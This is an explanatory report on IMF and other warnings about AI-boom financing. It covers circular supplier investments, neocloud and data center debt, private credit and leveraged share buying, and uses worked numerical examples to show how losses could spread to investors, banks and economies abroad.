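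Stan reports that a handful of firms hold most of the financing and the revenue promises. The average deal has $100 billion of commitments, but a few very large customers raise that average. The risks of the 14 deals are also linked. If one developer has signed contracts with four suppliers and can't pay, all four could lose revenue in the same week.

### When the customer buys only half

The scaled-down deal in the table shows how a loss would spread. A cloud company invests $10 billion in a developer, which borrows another $10.7 billion and commits to buy $46.7 billion of computing power over five years. The cloud company borrows the remaining $11 billion to help build the data centers. The rest of the example rests on invented figures:

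- Providing the computing power costs the supplier $28 billion, or 60 percent of the contract's value, and it spends most of this before the developer pays.
- Investors value the developer's whole business at $40 billion. After subtracting its debt, its shares are worth $29.3 billion, and the supplier owns about a third of them.

Now suppose the developer's own sales disappoint and it buys only half of what it promised. Investors halve their valuation of its business to $20 billion, and the price of its debt falls 10 percent. The table ignores interest, and amounts are in billions of dollars.

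| | Developer buys everything | Developer buys half |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's revenue from the contract | 46.7 | 23.3 |
| Supplier's profit on the contract | 18.7 | −4.7 |
| Value of the supplier's stake | 10 | 3.2 |
| Value of the developer's debt | 10.7 | 9.6 |

The supplier's revenue falls by half, but its profit becomes a loss because it has already paid for the data centers. Its stake in the developer loses 68 percent of its value, although the developer's business loses only 50 percent. Leverage causes the difference, because the developer still owes $10.7 billion and its shareholders absorb the whole fall. In total, the supplier is about $30 billion worse off than it expected, three times what it invested.

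The developer's lenders do better because its business is still worth almost twice what it owes them, down from nearly four times. They can expect full repayment and lose money only if they have to sell the debt early. If the business were worth only $8 billion, the shares would be worthless and the lenders would recover 75 cents on the dollar.

The supplier also owes the $11 billion it borrowed, whatever the developer does. A hyperscaler with a profitable advertising or software business would keep paying, and its bondholders might be little affected. A smaller supplier with few other customers could default.

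Two things could reduce the harm to the supplier. If it found out early enough to build only half the capacity, its costs would also halve and it would still make $9.3 billion on the contract. If it had already built everything but could rent the idle half to others at half the price, it would make $7 billion.

### Wrong-way risk and the "triple whammy"

When a customer gets into trouble, a supplier that has invested in it loses sales and part of its investment at the same time. The IMF calls this wrong-way risk. In a passage quoted by Stan, it wrote that the investments lose value "precisely when future revenue streams tied to them are impaired".

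The term comes from banking, where it describes a contract on which the other party owes more money just as it becomes less able to pay. Someone who buys insurance against a company's default from that company's subsidiary has this problem. The insurance pays out only if the company defaults, and by then the subsidiary may be bankrupt too.

A circular deal is worse for the supplier than two separate risks of the same size. Suppose the developer in the example has a one-in-five chance of buying only half. If that happens, the supplier loses $23.3 billion of profit on the contract and $6.8 billion on its stake. If it had instead put its $10 billion into an unrelated company with the same chance of the same loss, it would suffer both losses only one time in 25. The average loss is about $6 billion in either case, but the circular deal makes a combined loss of about $30 billion five times as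 likely.

Jason Wu, an IMF assistant director who co-wrote the IMF's summary, called the problem a "triple whammy" at a press briefing, according to a CNBC report that Stan cites. He probably meant the three blows in the example that he and Vamvakidis give in the summary, which are the supplier's lost sales, its shrunken stake and the fall in the price of the developer's debt.

The three losses may not all fall on the same company. The supplier bears two of them, and the developer's lenders bear the third. An investment fund that owned the supplier's shares, the developer's shares and the developer's debt could suffer all three, even though it might have bought these holdings as separate investments.

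The losses can also lead to further losses. The developer in the example received $20.7 billion from the deal but promised to spend $46.7 billion, so it needs another $26 billion. Suppose it planned to get half of this from its customers and half from new investors. If customers pay what it expected but new investors provide nothing, it can buy only $33.7 billion of computing power, 28 percent less than it promised. The supplier then cuts its revenue forecast, which makes investors more nervous about other developers that need money.

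The main reason to take circular deals seriously, even when demand for AI is growing, is that they depend on investor confidence. According to EconoTimes, Georgieva warned in November that a loss of that confidence could weaken growth and threaten financial stability. A developer that pays for its purchases from its own sales would be much less vulnerable to such a loss.

A supplier that owns a large stake in a struggling developer has a reason to invest again, because the money might save both the stake and the contract. If the developer is only temporarily short of cash, this could prevent an unnecessary failure. If the developer's business is failing, the supplier is adding to a bad investment, and the supplier's accounts may continue to show healthy revenue until it stops investing. Outsiders will find it hard to tell the two cases apart.

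### Two disclosed deals

On November 18, 2025, Microsoft, Nvidia and Anthropic announced a deal that closely follows this pattern. Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of computing capacity from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business. Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Nvidia up to $10 billion. The capacity was to run on Nvidia's chips, so part of what Anthropic pays Microsoft would go to Nvidia.

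The deal has $2 of commitments for each dollar of equity, compared with $4.70 in the IMF's totals. It also shows several of the counting problems. The investments are "up to" amounts, and a tally that included both Anthropic's $30 billion commitment and Microsoft's orders for the chips would count some of the same spending twice. The announcement gave no figure for debt.

AMD, a chipmaker that competes with Nvidia, made a different kind of deal with OpenAI. In October 2025 it disclosed that OpenAI had agreed to install enough AMD chips over several years to use six gigawatts of electricity, starting with one gigawatt in the second half of 2026. In return, AMD gave OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares for one cent each. OpenAI earns this right in stages, as it buys more chips and as AMD's share price passes targets that rise to $600.

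In its deal with OpenAI, AMD pays with its own shares instead of investing cash. This protects AMD from some of the wrong-way risk, because if OpenAI buys fewer chips, it earns fewer shares, and AMD's cost falls along with its revenue. US accounting rules also generally treat shares given to a customer as a discount, which reduces the revenue the supplier reports. OpenAI also takes on wrong-way risk. If enthusiasm for AI fades, AMD's share price may miss its targets, and OpenAI would lose a source of money when other investors were also pulling back.

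The IMF has named the companies in both the Anthropic and AMD deals, but its published summary of the October review does not identify the 14 deals. In April the IMF listed AMD, Microsoft and Nvidia among the companies at the center of circular financing, and its chart of share-price jumps covered deals with OpenAI and Anthropic. The Anthropic deal fits the October description well, since a hyperscaler and another large company bought equity in a developer that promised to buy services. AMD's deal with OpenAI is a poor fit because AMD is not a hyperscaler and invested no cash.

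### When supplier finance works

Suppliers were financing their customers long before AI. General Motors set up a lending business in 1919 so people could buy its cars on credit, and aircraft makers have often helped airlines pay for planes. This can make sense because a supplier may understand the customer's plans better than a bank does, and it can take back and resell the goods if the customer stops paying. Supplier financing also lets a young company with willing buyers but little cash grow sooner.

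Much of this applies to AI. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI sector wipeout risks global financial contagion, IMF report warns*, chipmakers and the companies that supply memory and storage have already sold most of their production for years ahead. A chipmaker that lost a customer could then sell to the next company in the queue, like the supplier in the example who finds other tenants. The suppliers could also afford some losses, at least in the spring. In April, the IMF judged that hyperscalers and chip companies had paid for their investments without materially weakening their finances, and that less important firms had the weaker balance sheets.

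A long queue for chips is less reassuring if the companies in it also depend on supplier finance. If one developer fails because investors have lost confidence in AI, the others are likely to be short of money too, and the supplier may find few buyers for its spare chips. By contrast, a carmaker that repossesses a car after one driver loses a job can usually sell it to someone else.

The telecommunications boom of the late 1990s is a closer comparison. Lucent, an American maker of telephone equipment, lent money to young phone companies that used it to buy Lucent's products. When investors stopped funding these companies, several went bankrupt, including Winstar in April 2001. Lucent lost customers and had to write off loans at the same time. People eventually used far more telecommunications capacity than in 2001, but the growth came too late to repay many of those debts.

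Unlike Lucent's loans, much of the suppliers' money in today's deals is equity, on which a developer cannot default. By the IMF's totals, equity makes up almost half of the $620 billion that went to the customers, which makes them less fragile than if they had borrowed it all. But if a customer fails, its lenders are repaid before the suppliers that hold its equity, so some of the lenders' safety comes at the suppliers' expense.

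Supplier finance is therefore most defensible when the customer pays for most of its purchases with money from its own buyers, and when the supplier could lose its whole stake without having to borrow or cut spending. It helps if outside investors bought shares at the same price, because they weren't trying to win an order and so had no reason to overpay. The supplier should also be able to use the capacity for another customer.

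The arrangement is much weaker when each year's purchases depend on another round of investment. A supplier's backlog combines orders from customers with paying users and orders from customers that still have to raise the money. To judge the $1.4 trillion, investors would need to know how much of it customers could pay from their own sales, which depends on how quickly AI developers' revenue grows.

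## Neoclouds, data center developers and private lenders

AI developers also rent computing power from neoclouds, younger companies such as CoreWeave and Nebius that specialise in AI. Hyperscalers rent from neoclouds too when they cannot build fast enough. Data center developers own many of the data centers, arranging the land and power and then charging rent. Neoclouds and data center developers rarely have an older, profitable business that could pay their debts if AI disappoints. They borrow instead against their chips, buildings and contracts with customers.

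### Why the IMF sees possible weak links

Neoclouds and some other AI firms carry more debt and earn less than hyperscalers. According to Stan, the IMF wrote in October that this raises the possibility of weak links. In April the IMF had compared 73 companies in the AI supply chain and found that data center operators and power suppliers were among those with weaker balance sheets.

Engineering and construction contractors may also be vulnerable. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organisation owned by central banks, discussed them in its annual report in June. Its *Progress and peril* (2026) describes the contractors' balance sheets as comparatively weak, which leaves them exposed if hyperscalers cut their spending.

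As with circular deals, the damage from a neocloud's failure could spread beyond its investors. A hyperscaler that rents from the neocloud may lose capacity it has promised to customers. Lenders may also become more cautious about other neoclouds, which need new loans every time they expand.

Some neoclouds also need new loans to repay old ones. In October 2026 Nebius took a 364-day bridge loan from Citi while investors in high-yield bonds (bonds from riskier companies) waited for the US midterm elections to pass, according to Second Order by TKN's *Neoclouds Stack* (2026). A borrower expects to replace a bridge loan with a longer one. If investors will not lend when the bridge loan falls due, a neocloud can run out of cash even though its data centers are full and its customers are paying.

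The table shows three longer-term ways to borrow. "Tenant" here means whoever rents the chips or the building.

| Form of borrowing | Usual lenders | What secures the debt | If the tenant leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan secured on chips | Private credit funds and banks | The chips and the customer's contract | Lenders can take the chips and rent them out or sell them |
| Separate company that owns a data center | Private credit funds, insurers and bond managers | The data center, the lease and sometimes a guarantee | The guarantee may cover part of the loss, and the company needs a new tenant |
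| Securities backed by rents | Bond funds, insurers and other investors | Rents or mortgages on one or more data centers | Investors in the riskiest securities lose money first |

### Loans secured on chips

A neocloud that has signed a large contract can set up a subsidiary to hold the contract and buy the chips. The subsidiary borrows most of the money for the chips. The customer's payments first cover electricity and other running costs, then interest and loan repayments, and the neocloud keeps the rest. If the subsidiary defaults, its lenders can take over the chips and the contract without waiting behind the neocloud's other creditors.

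CoreWeave helped establish this kind of loan. In August 2023 it announced a $2.3 billion loan, secured on Nvidia chips, from lenders led by the investment firms Magnetar Capital and Blackstone. The same two firms led a $7.5 billion loan in May 2024. The IMF does not name CoreWeave in its published summary of the October report.

A neocloud lender's protection depends as much on the borrower's customers as on its chips. Microsoft provided 62 percent of CoreWeave's revenue in 2024, so CoreWeave's lenders were relying heavily on one of the world's most creditworthy companies. Lenders have much weaker protection when a neocloud's main customer is a loss-making AI developer, even if the chips are identical.

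Lenders take a further risk when the loan lasts longer than the customer's contract. In an invented example, a neocloud buys chips for $1.25 billion. It borrows $1 billion of that at 10 percent interest and repays it over five years in equal yearly payments of $264 million. Its customer has signed for three years at $450 million a year. Running costs are $120 million a year, which leaves $330 million a year for the lenders and the neocloud. Amounts in the table are in millions of dollars.

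| Year | Interest | Repayment | Debt at end of year | Source of the money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 164 | 836 | Signed contract |
| 2 | 84 | 180 | 656 | Signed contract |
| 3 | 66 | 198 | 458 | Signed contract |
| 4 | 46 | 218 | 240 | Renewal or new customer |
| 5 | 24 | 240 | 0 | Renewal or new customer |

When the contract ends, the neocloud still owes $458 million, or 46 percent of what it borrowed. Including interest, it must pay $528 million over the last two years of the loan, and no customer has yet committed to pay any of that.

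To keep up its payments, the neocloud must earn $384 million a year from the chips, which means charging 85 percent of the original price. Newer chips may by then do the same work more cheaply. If the neocloud can charge only half the original price, it will have $105 million a year left after running costs, $159 million less than it needs for its payments.

The lenders could instead take the chips and sell them. They would get all their money back if the chips sold for 37 percent of what they cost. At 20 percent, they would receive $250 million and lose $208 million. They would probably sell at a bad time, because a customer is most likely to leave when computing power is plentiful and cheap.

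Lenders can reduce this risk by taking all the spare cash while the contract lasts. If they received $330 million each year, the debt after three years would be $239 million instead of $458 million. They could also lend less. The three-year contract could fully repay a loan of up to about $820 million. A chip-backed loan can therefore be fairly safe if the contract repays most of it, and two loans of the same size and length can carry very different risks depending on how much their contracts repay.

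### A data center in a separate company

A hyperscaler can avoid borrowing the whole cost of a data center by having a separate company build it. BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026) describes the usual arrangement. Several investors put equity into the company, which borrows the rest from private credit funds and other institutions. The hyperscaler typically owns a minority stake and signs a long lease, and the company uses the rent to pay interest and repay its debt. The hyperscaler may also guarantee some of the company's obligations.

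The hyperscaler thus pays rent over many years instead of a large sum upfront, and most of the debt stays off its balance sheet. The lenders get a borrower whose income comes from a tenant with a high credit rating.

Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana is the best-known case, though the IMF's published summary does not mention it. Eufinger and Sakasai describe its financing as a $27 billion joint venture between Meta and Blue Owl, a private credit firm. When Meta announced the deal in October 2025, it said Blue Owl's funds would own 80 percent of the venture and Meta 20 percent. PIMCO was the main buyer of the venture's debt, which runs until 2049.

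Meta's first lease lasts four years, although Meta can extend it. That alone would be poor security for debt that lasts more than two decades, so Meta gave the venture a residual-value guarantee for the first 16 years of operation. If Meta leaves and the campus is worth less than an agreed amount, Meta has to pay the difference, up to a limit.

Suppose a company of this kind owes its lenders $20 billion and the tenant has guaranteed that the data center will be worth $22 billion. The tenant leaves, and the data center turns out to be worth $12 billion. Without a limit on the guarantee, the tenant would pay the $10 billion difference and the lenders would be repaid in full. If the guarantee were limited to $6 billion, the company would have only $18 billion, so its shareholders would lose everything and its lenders would lose $2 billion.

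A hyperscaler is most likely to have to pay out on such a guarantee when demand for data centers has fallen, and that drop would probably hurt its own cloud business too. Suppliers that invest in their customers run the same wrong-way risk.

Published debt figures may reveal little about the obligation. Shaping Tomorrow's *Off the Books* (2026) puts Meta's guarantee at $28 billion and says companies record no liability for such guarantees. It relies on Fortune's account of research by the rating agency Moody's. Under US accounting rules, a tenant's lease liability includes only the part of a residual-value guarantee that the tenant will probably have to pay. Leases also stay off the balance sheet until the tenant can start using the building.

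Moody's estimated that the five largest US hyperscalers had committed to $969 billion of future data center rent at the end of 2025. Leases that had not yet started accounted for $662 billion, equal to 113 percent of the companies' debt as Moody's measures it. That percentage overstates the relative size of the rents because it compares payments due over many years with debt owed today. If the companies paid the $662 billion evenly over 15 years, it would be worth about $440 billion today at an interest rate of 5.5 percent, which is still about three-quarters of their debt.

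Eufinger and Sakasai put hyperscalers' off-balance-sheet financing at roughly $65 billion, far less than the Moody's figure. Their figure covers money raised through deals such as Meta's, while the Moody's figure covers all future data center rent, including rent to ordinary landlords. Adding the two would count some obligations twice.

The BIS box calls these arrangements "shadow borrowing" because they work much like debt. The term fits Meta's deal fairly well, since Meta must either keep paying rent or risk a large payment when it leaves. Under a short lease without a guarantee, the tenant could leave and the lenders would bear the loss, so only the contract shows who bears the risk that nobody wants the data center.

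### Securities backed by data center rents

The owner of a finished data center can also borrow through securitization. It transfers the rents, or a mortgage on the building, to a separate entity that sells senior and junior bonds to investors. Senior bondholders get their money first and accept a lower interest rate than junior bondholders, who take losses sooner.

Data center owners use two main types of securitization. Asset-backed securities are usually backed by the rents and fees from a group of data centers, and commercial mortgage-backed securities are backed by mortgages. Vantage Data Centers made an early sale of asset-backed securities in 2018, years before the AI boom, raising about $1.1 billion from bonds backed by its tenants' payments. The IMF's published work does not name the deal.

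In April the IMF discussed this market in a box on data centers as commercial real estate. Owners had sold $46 billion of these securities since 2018, about 70 percent of them asset-backed, and sales of both types reached a record in 2025. The IMF still called securitization a niche source of funding, citing a forecast of $150 billion by 2028, about 5 percent of the $2.9 trillion in expected data center spending.

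The IMF said data centers had been the best-performing type of commercial property but listed several risks. Owners depend on a few very large tenants, and new technology can make a building outdated. Some developers build before they know when tenants will need the space. Connecting a data center to the power grid can take two to seven years, and a developer whose building is ready before its power supply may owe interest while collecting no rent.

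Dependence on a few tenants weakens the main protection that securitization offers. Suppose ten data centers each bring in $10 million a year after costs, and the senior bondholders need $60 million of the $100 million total. If each data center has a different tenant, with a 5 percent chance of leaving regardless of what the others do, income falls below $60 million only if five or more leave, and the chance of that is about one in 16,000. If one company rents six of the ten and has the same 5 percent chance of leaving, the chance of a shortfall is at least one in 20.

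Investors can run into the same problem by lending to several projects. The regional news outlet EnterpriseAM reports that OpenAI alone has committed to more than $1.4 trillion of long-term computing contracts, and warns that several lenders are funding projects that depend on the same few buyers. (The IMF's total for the 14 circular deals is also $1.4 trillion, but it measures something different.) An insurer might own a chip-backed loan, a share of a data center company's debt and some securitized bonds, and find that all three depend on OpenAI's payments.

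Banks often finance data center construction and expect longer-term investors to replace their loans once the building is finished. The IMF warned that a sharp cut in AI spending, together with tighter credit, could leave data center borrowers unable to refinance. The banks would then have to extend their loans or accept a loss. But a building with a grid connection may remain useful after its chips are obsolete, so lenders could recover more on loans secured by buildings than on loans secured by chips if other tenants want the space.

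### How much private credit depends on AI

Private credit has grown partly because regulators tightened bank rules after the 2008 financial crisis and partly because private lenders can act fast and tailor loans to borrowers, according to the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of financial authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions. In a summary of its May report on the market, the FSB (2026) estimated private credit at $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion at the end of 2024.

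Private credit funds mostly lend to mid-sized companies in many industries, so only part of their lending is related to AI. In April the IMF described the average fund's exposure to AI-related industries as modest, but noted that total lending to these industries had grown rapidly. The FSB lists technology, healthcare and services among the sectors where lending is concentrated, but "technology" includes software companies as well as data centers.

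Private lenders have also lent to companies that AI's success could hurt. According to the IMF, roughly a fifth of direct loans, which funds make to companies without going through a bank or the bond market, went to software companies. Investors feared that AI would take those companies' business. If AI disappoints, a fund's software loans could therefore do better while its data center loans do worse. A rise in software defaults would not show that data center debt was going bad.

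AI's share of private credit could grow quickly. MUFG expected private credit to provide $800 billion for data centers through 2028, which equals 40 to 53 percent of the whole private credit market at the end of 2024, as the FSB measures it. This comparison gives only an idea of scale, because the two figures may be based on different definitions of private credit and some loans will be repaid before 2028 ends. The IMF gave the same $800 billion figure in April, citing Morgan Stanley estimates from July 2025, before hyperscalers raised their spending plans. It noted that the true amount could be meaningfully higher.

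Nobody seems to know the current share precisely. The FSB found that regulators lack detailed information on individual funds and loans and define private credit differently. It proposed that they track a common set of measures, including how concentrated the lending is and how closely funds are tied to banks and insurers. To judge the risk from AI, regulators would also need to know which tenant pays for each data center loan and each lender's exposure to that tenant.

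The FSB's other concerns apply to private credit in general. Borrowers tend to be weaker and more indebted than those in comparable public markets, and more of them now pay interest by adding it to what they owe. Few have a public credit rating, and some lenders rely on private ratings, sometimes from little-known agencies. Because the loans are rarely traded, a fund may be slow to admit that one has lost value. Debt on a data center leased to a hyperscaler can be much safer, but investors still have to value it without a daily market price.

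### When lenders need cash

Insurers and pension funds supply much of the money for private credit. According to Vamvakidis and Wu, these investors have been putting more into assets that are hard to sell. They can usually wait because their obligations are far in the future, and they earn extra interest for doing so, but holding such assets becomes dangerous if they suddenly need cash.

One reason they might is that they have also increased their use of derivatives, contracts whose value depends on something else, such as interest rates. An investor losing money on a derivative may have to hand over cash within a day. Suppose a pension fund with $100 million, including $25 million in private loans, has to pay $15 million. It cannot sell the loans in time, so it sells government bonds or shares, which raises private loans from 25 to 29 percent of its assets. In September 2022, British pension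 funds in this position sold government bonds so quickly that the Bank of England had to step in and buy some.

Vamvakidis and Wu add that pension funds and insurers increasingly use the same asset managers, which makes them more likely to sell the same assets at once. If data center loans ran into trouble and nobody could sell them, investors could push down the prices of government or hyperscaler bonds by selling those instead, because they are easier to sell.

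Insurers owned by private equity firms are more exposed to structured securities, such as securitized bonds. These made up about 27 percent of their portfolios at the end of 2024, compared with around 12 percent for other large insurers. The Asian Banker's *FSB flags supervisory data gaps across 2t private credit market* reports these figures from BIS analysis cited by the FSB. In some cases the private equity firm also manages the securities, so it may earn fees for putting its insurer's money into its own products, which gives it less reason to be strict about quality. The figures cover all structured securities, of which data center bonds are a small part.

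The European Central Bank has estimated how much pension funds and insurers could lose through their private credit holdings if AI revenue disappoints, according to Shaping Tomorrow. In its scenario, pension funds lost 5 to 6 percent of total assets and insurers around 4 percent. If an insurer's capital equaled 10 percent of its assets, a 4 percent loss would use up two-fifths of that capital unless policyholders shared the loss.

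Direct-lending funds face a different problem because they have promised to lend more whenever their borrowers ask. Suppose a fund has promised 20 companies $10 million each but keeps only $50 million in cash, because it expects no more than five to borrow at the same time. If other lenders pull back and 15 companies draw on the fund, it has to find another $100 million. It can borrow from a bank or sell loans at a discount, and it will probably turn away new borrowers. Vamvakidis and Wu warn that this would reduce credit to the companies that need it most.

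The fund's own investors might want their money back at the same time. Insurance Journal's *FSB Watchdog Flags Risks in Banks’ Growing Private Credit Ties* (2026) reports that the FSB is concerned about how private credit funds are marketed to wealthy individuals, particularly in the United States. Many of these funds let investors withdraw some money each quarter, although the funds' loans last for years. In April the IMF tested several of them, assuming that investors withdrew 5 percent of each fund's value every quarter. Under mild stress, the funds could meet these withdrawals for about 9 to 11 quarters. Under moderate stress, with no new borrowing, they ran out of cash after 5 to 7 quarters.

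The IMF expected the money to run out much sooner in a severe shock, when companies draw on their credit lines and the funds cannot renew their own debts. But funds can limit withdrawals, and those that offer regular withdrawals held only about a fifth of direct loans. The IMF concluded in April that the danger to the wider financial system appeared contained. However, limits at one fund may lead investors in others to try to withdraw before they face the same restriction.

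Banks finance many of these lenders. The FSB counted about $220 billion of bank credit lines to private credit funds, including undrawn amounts, but commercial estimates run from $270 billion to $500 billion. The October GFSR reported that US banks' exposures to private equity and private credit had risen 30 percent this year, according to the World Socialist Web Site. The IMF did not think these exposures posed a systemic risk on their own, though it said they could become "a meaningful source of losses under severe stress".

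A neocloud might struggle to refinance a bridge loan that fell due while private credit funds were saving cash for their existing borrowers and banks were limiting their lending to those funds. This could happen even if the neocloud had a signed contract with a good customer.

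## How an AI correction would reach investors and banks

Some investors borrow to buy shares in AI companies. This debt is separate from the debt that finances data centers, because buyers of existing shares pay the previous owner, not the company. An AI company could repay all its lenders on time while some of its shareholders went bankrupt on their own loans.

According to 金融界's *IMF报告警告全球经济与金融风险* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial site, the IMF listed three groups whose borrowing is growing in the AI boom: AI companies, hedge funds (which invest for institutions and wealthy people and face few limits on borrowing), and members of the public who borrow to buy AI shares. The IMF warned that if AI asset prices fell, this borrowing would make forced selling more likely and share prices much more volatile.

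### Margin loans and forced selling

A margin loan is a loan from a broker, secured on the investor's shares. The investor's equity is the value of the shares minus the loan, and the broker requires this equity to stay above a set percentage of the shares' value. If it falls below that percentage, the broker makes a margin call, and the investor must add cash or sell shares. If the investor does neither, the broker sells the shares.

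Suppose the broker requires 30 percent, and an investor buys $200,000 of AI shares with $100,000 of savings and a $100,000 loan. The margin call comes when the shares are worth less than

loan / (1 − required percentage) = $100,000 / 0.7 = about $143,000

which is a fall of nearly 29 percent. If the shares drop 35 percent overnight, to $130,000, the investor's own money shrinks to $30,000, or 23 percent of the value. An investor with no spare cash has to sell $30,000 of shares to repay part of the loan. That leaves $100,000 of shares and $70,000 of debt, and the investor's own money is again 30 percent of the total.

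The sale makes part of the loss permanent. If the share price later recovers completely, the remaining shares will be worth about $154,000, and the investor will have $84,000 after subtracting the debt. The investor will have lost $16,000 before interest, while someone who had bought the same shares without borrowing would have lost nothing.

Investors with more debt have to sell sooner. The table shows three investors who each bought $100 of shares and face the same 30 percent requirement. None has spare cash or sold anything before the fall. Amounts are in dollars.

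| Fall in share price | Sales by investor who borrowed 30 | Sales by investor who borrowed 50 | Sales by investor who borrowed 60 | Total sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 0 | 0 | 13 | 13 |
| 30% | 0 | 3 | 37 | 40 |
| 40% | 0 | 27 | 60 | 87 |

A 10 percent fall forces nobody to sell. A 20 percent fall forces some selling, and a 40 percent fall forces more than six times as much. A market that has been through several small declines without trouble may therefore still be vulnerable to a large one. Forced sales also push prices down further. If the most indebted investor's sales turn a 20 percent fall into a 30 percent fall, the investor who borrowed $50 has to sell too.

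US rules generally prevent ordinary investors from borrowing more than half the price of the shares they buy. The investor who borrowed $60 is therefore more likely to be a hedge fund, or someone using derivatives to get the same effect.

### Hedge funds and the 15 percent figure

Hedge funds' gross assets, which include assets bought with borrowed money, grew from $3.9 trillion in early 2013 to $12.6 trillion in early 2026, according to Peck's report on the GFSR's hedge fund chapter, *IMF paper warns of hedge fund risks* (2026). They have doubled since a low point in early 2020. Part of this growth reflects higher share prices. Hedge funds still hold only about 5 percent of the nonbank financial sector's assets, according to Xinhua's *IMF：对冲基金快速扩张或放大市场风险* (2026).

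The IMF measures borrowing in the stock market by adding hedge funds' gross equity positions to margin loans. The total has grown since 2024 and now equals about 15 percent of advanced economies' gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything an economy produces in a year), according to Stan. Their combined GDP is roughly $70 trillion, so the total is a little over $10 trillion.

The $10 trillion measure covers shares in every industry and adds the value of investments to the value of loans, so it is not the amount investors owe on AI shares. Margin loans are probably the smaller part, since US brokers' margin lending passed $1 trillion only in 2025.

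A gross figure can also overstate how much hedge funds would lose, because they often bet on some shares and against others. To bet against a share, a fund sells it short, which means borrowing it and selling it in the hope of buying it back later for less. Suppose a fund with $100 of its clients' money owns $150 of AI shares and has sold short $130 of other shares. Its gross position is $280, but its net position, the difference between the two, is only $20. If all shares fall 10 percent, the fund loses $15 on the shares it owns and gains $13 on the ones it sold short, so it loses $2 rather than the $28 that its gross position might suggest.

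In an AI correction, though, AI shares would fall more than others. If they fell 30 percent and the others fell 5 percent, the same fund would lose $45 on its AI shares and gain only $6.50 on the others, so its clients would lose more than a third of their money. The net figure would therefore badly understate the danger from a fall concentrated in AI, although the gross figure exaggerates the danger from a general fall in share prices.

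After such a loss, the fund's lenders would want it to reduce its positions. It would have to sell AI shares and buy back the shares it had sold short, which would hurt every other fund with similar positions. Nordqvist (2026), in *Crowded hedge fund trades can deepen market falls, IMF research finds*, describes this problem and adds that client withdrawals can also force a fund to sell. In August 2007, several funds that picked shares with similar computer models lost heavily within days as they cut their positions, while the wider US market barely moved.

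The IMF sees benefits as well as risks in hedge funds. In ordinary trading they often buy what others want to sell, which steadies prices. They have also reportedly reduced some of their borrowing against US and euro area government bonds without obvious market strain. That is encouraging, but conditions were fairly calm at the time. A fund facing margin calls on AI shares might have to sell its government bonds in a hurry, as British pension funds did in 2022.

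### From a disappointment to a fall in share prices

The IMF's October *World Economic Outlook* (2026) describes how an AI correction might affect the world economy. 凤凰网's *IMF推演AI繁荣三种结局* (2026), a Chinese news article relaying The Wall Street Journal's account, outlines three possible futures. In the best one, widespread use of AI raises productivity, and the economy grows quickly without much inflation. In another, AI works as promised but chipmakers cannot keep up with demand, so inflation and interest rates rise before the benefits arrive. In the worst, AI disappoints or AI companies earn far less than expected, and investors lose confidence. The IMF stressed that the worst case was not a forecast and did not say which of the three was most likely.

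Events other than bad results could also trigger a correction. The IMF mentioned AI systems running out of control and devastating cyberattacks carried out with AI, according to 凤凰网. 后 adds court rulings on AI development. Such events could bring down share prices even while AI companies were reporting good profits, because investors would expect tighter rules or fewer customers.

Chip shares fell on October 13 after the head of the chipmaker Broadcom compared many AI investors to gamblers in a casino, according to 金融界. The fall suggests that investors had become nervous, though a one-day drop is hardly a correction.

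A fall in a few companies' shares would now move the whole US market. The seven largest American technology companies make up more than 35 percent of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, compared with 12 percent a decade ago. If their shares fell 40 percent and nothing else changed, the index would lose 14 percent, compared with about 5 percent at their old weight. The seven include Apple and Tesla, which depend less directly on selling AI, so their combined weight is only a rough measure of the market's exposure to AI.

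### Wider spreads and canceled investment

Lower share prices make it harder to raise money. A company that sells new shares gets less for each one. Lenders also have less protection, because the shareholders' stake, which absorbs losses first, is worth less, so they ask for a wider credit spread or refuse to lend. The IMF expects a reassessment of AI to tighten financial conditions in this way and to cut investment sharply.

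A mild version of an AI correction happened during the week of the IMF's meetings in Bangkok. According to 凤凰网, worries about borrowing costs and AI laboratories' profits pushed down chip shares and the bonds of CoreWeave and other AI infrastructure companies. Two Australian data center companies then postponed their initial public offerings, blaming volatile markets, a delay that did not require any lender to lose money.

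Canceled investment would directly reduce economic activity. The economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that the United States will spend more than $10 trillion on data centers and related infrastructure in the seven years to 2032, an average of about 3.6 percent of GDP a year. Canceling a third of that would cut spending by about 1.2 percent of GDP a year.

The US economy would lose less than the full drop in AI investment, because much of the equipment is imported and canceling an import does not reduce American production. The cancellations would instead hurt the Asian economies that supply chips, data storage and other equipment. The BIS credits AI investment with lifting those economies and helping US growth exceed expectations.

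### Household wealth

Households that lose money on shares tend to spend less. Economists often estimate that spending falls by 2 to 5 cents a year for each dollar of lost wealth. At 3 cents, a loss of $10 trillion would reduce household spending in the US by $300 billion a year, or about 1 percent of GDP.

Such a cut would also affect other countries, because American consumer spending accounts for nearly 20 percent of the world's GDP. Share prices influence that spending more than they influence spending in most other countries (S&P Global, 2025). The United Nations' economics department, UN DESA (2026), warned in January that a disorderly fall in AI-related prices could reduce household wealth and consumption.

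The IMF does not expect households to start a financial crisis. Their debts have become less of a burden in recent years and their wealth has grown, so most could take a loss without defaulting on a mortgage. But the IMF said a fall in house or share prices could hurt poorer households disproportionately. These households own few shares, so a stock market fall would probably hurt them through lost jobs and lower wages as richer customers cut back.

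### Losses abroad

Athanasios Vamvakidis, a deputy director at the IMF, said that the rest of the world's exposure to US assets, especially those related to AI, was at a record high, according to 金融界. Pension funds and savers in other countries therefore share in the gains while prices are rising, but they would also share in the losses from a correction.

The dollar weakens in the IMF's worst case, which could make those losses worse. If US shares fell 30 percent and the dollar fell 10 percent against the euro, a European investor who had not insured against currency changes would lose 37 percent. In many past crises, by contrast, the dollar rose as investors looked for safety, which reduced losses for foreigners who owned American assets. A weaker dollar would help some others, though, such as companies in poorer countries that earn local currency but owe dollars.

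The IMF expects the American market to lose the most, followed by Asian markets, with smaller losses in Britain and the euro area. Asia would lose exports as well as wealth. South Korea's exports were more than 80 percent higher in September than a year earlier, and Japan's were up by a fifth, according to 凤凰网. In several Asian economies, the export boom has hidden weak consumer spending. The United States and China account for over three-quarters of net demand for imported chips and other AI equipment (Kurtenbach, 2026, *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*), so the exporters would struggle to find other buyers of that size.

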